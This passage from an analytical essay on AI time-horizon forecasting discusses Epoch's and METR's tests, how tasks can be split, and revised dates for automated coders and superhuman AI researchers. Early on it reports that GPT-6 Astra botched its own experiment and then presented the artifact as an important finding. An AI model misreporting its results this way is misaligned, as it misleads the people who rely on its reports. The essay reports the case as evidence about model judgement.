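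*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result, and someone would still have had to find and fix the mistakes, so Hong, Burnham and Bye don't take the score to mean that 65% of the work is ready for automation.

Some of the failures are hard to blame on missing context. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities, even though its own experiment contained everything it needed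 to notice the mistake.

Ho noted that an AI might fail even with all the relevant context, but he thought his argument didn't depend on this. By late 2026 this problem had become more important, because agents could find much more of the context they needed but still made poor choices about how to use it.

Epoch's results also somewhat understate what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The test is still good evidence about those tasks, but Epoch's work also includes at least one task that AI can mostly do.

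The November test, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), reached the same conclusion about the newer models.

### Tasks that require judgement

METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Summaries of the study differ on this claim, so it is less certain than the broader finding that models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

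Even a complete failure on this task would be hard to interpret, because to design an evaluation that METR wants, a model needs to know which ones METR already has, what has gone wrong with them and which risks its staff worry about. Ho's careers email similarly requires knowing how Epoch works internally. Another of METR's tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, requires little knowledge of any workplace, and models still did worse than people. This points to a weakness in judgement itself, which is relevant to Ho's request for feedback, the one email in his list that called for expertise.

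*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test on longer work. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and agents tried to answer them with thousands of dollars' worth of computing credits. The agents couldn't yet do this kind of open-ended research. Two papers make a small sample, but because they were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

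### Would automating every one-second task automate the economy?

Cutting work into pieces so small that each one is easy might help with tasks that are hard to hand over because they are tied to other work. Ho calls an extreme version of this idea absurd. In that version, any large task can in principle be split into one-second tasks, so an AI that could do every one-second task could automate the whole economy. He gives two reasons for rejecting it.

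One reason is that short tasks often depend on context from the rest of the job. Typing the next word of a report takes about a second, but choosing the right word requires knowing what the report has said so far and what it is for. A worker who hasn't seen the rest of the report would have to learn this first, which takes much longer than a second.

The other is credit assignment, or working out which steps caused a good or bad result. An hour contains 3,600 one-second steps. If the report turns out badly, it may be very hard to tell which steps went wrong, and so what to correct or how to train the AI to do better. Small errors also add up. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of being right and nobody fixed any mistakes, the whole hour would go right only about 3% of the time. To get through half of such hours without a mistake, the AI could get only about one step in 5,200 wrong.

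Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, agrees with Ho about short tasks but thinks longer ones are different. In March 2026 Cotra argued that a typical one-hour task, such as fixing one failing software test, is nearly impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on what the previous ones revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, splits a little more easily, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project is quite practical to divide, and one requiring several years of work almost always needs dividing.

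She suspects that many long projects are collections of shorter tasks, just as an arithmetic test with 100 questions is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. METR defines tasks by the same reasoning and would count 1,000 unrelated one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. A typical long task for METR is fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

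If Cotra is right, AI may not need a one-year horizon to complete a year-long project. Once agents could reliably do tasks of perhaps 80 hours, some could act as managers and divide the project among the rest. With good enough records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Such projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. Cotra stresses that these projects had unusually exact specifications.

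She doubts that the idea will fully work. Even on well-documented projects, people benefit a great deal from an intuitive sense of the whole, which task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would, so she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

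Ho's and Cotra's arguments are compatible because they concern different lengths of task and different ways of working. When agents build a program from scratch, they can write down every decision for later agents. Writing an email about last week's meeting is also a small part of a long project, but the people who did the earlier parts kept much of what mattered in their heads.

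## Forecasting from time horizons, and how forecasters replied

Ho accepts the exponential trend on software benchmarks, but he puts more weight on the seven-month doubling time than on the one-hour horizon, because the one-hour figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. He thinks this partly explains why some researchers expected advanced AI to arrive much later than it does in AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He thinks another important reason is uncertainty about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow AI research, a question he left for a later essay.

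### How AI 2027 used time horizons

In a footnote to his essay for Epoch AI, Ho stresses that AI 2027's "time horizon extension" forecast predicts a "superhuman coder", not broad automation. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply, but it might still be unable to do other work, such as answering email.

The method needs a current time horizon, a growth rate, and the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. If the required 80% horizon is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 8,000-fold, which is 13 doublings. That would take about seven and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or a little over four years if it doubles every four months.

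AI 2027 also considered superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the previous one, n doublings take

D(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

months. With D = 4 and r = 0.9, 13 doublings take about 30 months instead of 52. Even an infinite number would take only 40 months.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa accepted that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, because an AGI would have an infinite time horizon. But there is little data on how strong the effect will be. He pointed out that in the AI Futures Project's later model, the setting for how difficulty changes from one doubling to the next can put the arrival of an "automated coder" anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

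The required horizon is also a guess. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that Kokotajlo had cut his median requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time. Kwa doubts that such long horizons have a clear meaning. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no interaction with people, so they can't be used to tell which.

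Ho's three reasons don't apply equally to AI 2027's forecast. Domain matters less than it does for email, because the forecast was about coding. Using 80% horizons also partly addresses the reliability problem. Missing context is still a serious problem, because engineers at an AI company rely on knowledge of the company's code and their colleagues, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks.

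### How much delay does a shorter horizon imply?

Suppose time horizons on real work are k times shorter than METR's but double equally fast, every D months. Real work reaches any given horizon once it has made up the factor of k, which takes log2(k) doublings. The delay is therefore

D × log2(k)

| Real-work horizons are shorter by | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months |
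|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| 13 times | 26 months | 13 months |
| 40 times | 37 months | 19 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 24 months |

The gap between METR's software tasks and OpenAI's delegated research in March 2026 is roughly a factor of 13, and the low end of METR's estimate for visual computer use is a factor of 40. Even a hundredfold gap delays a forecast by only two to four years, so someone who expects automation decades later than AI 2027 forecasts needs another reason, such as slower growth in time horizons on real work.

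If the real-work horizon doubles every D' months, and D' is longer than the METR horizon's doubling time D, the delay is D' × log2(k) months, where k is how many times shorter the real-work horizon is at the start, plus D' − D months for each doubling between the starting METR horizon and the target. For example, if the METR horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months, while the real-work horizon starts 40 times shorter and doubles every seven months, the real-work horizon reaches one hour 37 months after the METR horizon does, and one month (167 working hours) 62 months after.

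### Time horizons since Ho's essay

The time horizons METR measured have grown much faster than the seven-month trend. Estimates for GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 come from METR scores that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Estimate reported | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval, where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | |
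| o3 | Spring 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | |

The last row comes from press coverage of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, horizons grew about fortyfold in 20 months, or one doubling every 3.7 months, which is close to the reported rate. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the November horizon would have been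 about seven hours.

Earlier estimates also showed the speed-up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024. METR updated its tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new estimates, put growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The figure reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

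The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the faster growth since Ho's essay, because the best models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then. The flat stretch is more of a problem for forecasts that rely on growth before 2025.

These figures also give a rough answer to Ho's question about ten-minute tasks. If horizons on real work are 40 times shorter than on METR's tasks, the best models of March 2025 had a 50% horizon of about a minute and a half on real work. A ten-minute 50% horizon on real work would require a 50% horizon of 6.7 hours on METR's tasks, which the best models reached around the start of 2026. A ten-minute 80% horizon would require a 50% horizon of about 27 hours on METR's tasks, assuming METR's curve with b = 1, and the best models reached that later in 2026.

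### Is the doubling time the safer number?

Kwa still defended the trend in January 2026, although he said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He considered the original paper's main results to be the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2030.

A later reanalysis supports him on measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the delay formula, an error that large moves a forecast by only about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

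The doubling time could be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, because the measured times would then understate how long those tasks take compared with the easier ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham made a similar point about METR's longer tasks, most of which had only estimated times. A consistent error in those estimates could make AI seem to speed up more or less than it really did. The problem probably remains, because Faisal reports that most human times in the November tasks are also estimates.

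An accurate measure of past growth also doesn't guarantee that future growth will match it. Ho and Kwa preferred the trend in time horizons to the level, but that trend has roughly doubled in speed. A 40-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, about three years before Kwa's date.

Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI automates. An AI that needs half as many corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each correction takes a person longer. Forecasting when companies will save labour therefore requires data on how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for results and checking them.

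### Does real work improve as quickly?

Kwa predicted a constant gap in his forum reply to Ho, but in his January note he gives a reason why performance on real work might fall further behind. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so they resemble the training tasks in a way that much ordinary work does not.

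The November update gives some evidence of progress on work that a program can't score. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar" on METR's task of designing AI evaluations, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

The strongest case for a widening gap comes from the author and investor Ramez Naam, who addresses much the same question as Ho with newer data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI work inside the companies. He estimates horizons on METR's scale by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. AI 2027's predictions are more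 than 110 times both companies' figures. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. According to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June. Slow progress inside OpenAI can't explain all of that increase. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 2.2 in four months, so the gap wouldn't have tripled by October even if OpenAI's horizon hadn't grown at all. The forecasts he used must have risen faster than METR's reported trend.

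The 50% figures instead suggest a stable gap. A 40-hour METR horizon is 12 to 15 times as long as the roughly three-hour horizon that OpenAI's October results imply, and the ratio in March was about 13. But the March ratio is so uncertain that the gap could have grown or shrunk severalfold.

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. The conversion looks reasonable for OpenAI. It gives an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours (33 times 16 minutes), close to the 10 hours that METR's curve with b = 1 gives for a 50% horizon of 40 hours. His 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September is harder to accept, because it would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, well above the working week reported in November. His largest ratios for METR-based estimates, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, depend on that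 26.7-hour estimate.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Such a lead could affect Naam's comparison of their internal results with the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's internal results with estimates for matching models. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

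The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious for an 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes give agents work that nobody could complete as described, whereas METR tries to make its tasks fair. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible and success on the rest follows METR's curve with b = 1. If the overall 50% horizon is three hours, the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. With no impossible tasks, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. Nobody has shown that 15% is the right share, but a small share of impossible tasks can make an AI look incapable of even short work. Tasks that are impossible only for AI would have the same effect. The 50% ratio is less sensitive to this problem, so it is a better guide to how far real work lags behind.

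### Forecasters' new dates

Cotra's forecasts were about METR's software tasks, not a response to Ho. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours weeks later. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. The horizon of a working week reported in November is well above the January median but well below the revised guess.

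The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project considers this milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

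By August the project relied less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in the method, including doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In their simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

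This avoids converting test results into working hours, but uplift is also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR said was probably too low. After weighing all the evidence, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070.

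Their dates moved again in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

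All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided companies don't deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That prediction covers Ho's email, which AI 2027's prediction of a superhuman coder does not.

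Cotra (2026) reached a similar view from the same assessment, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Ho's objections to time horizons do little to weaken these newer forecasts, because a company's overall rate of progress already reflects unreliable agents, missing context and limited computing power for experiments. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the forecasts. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.
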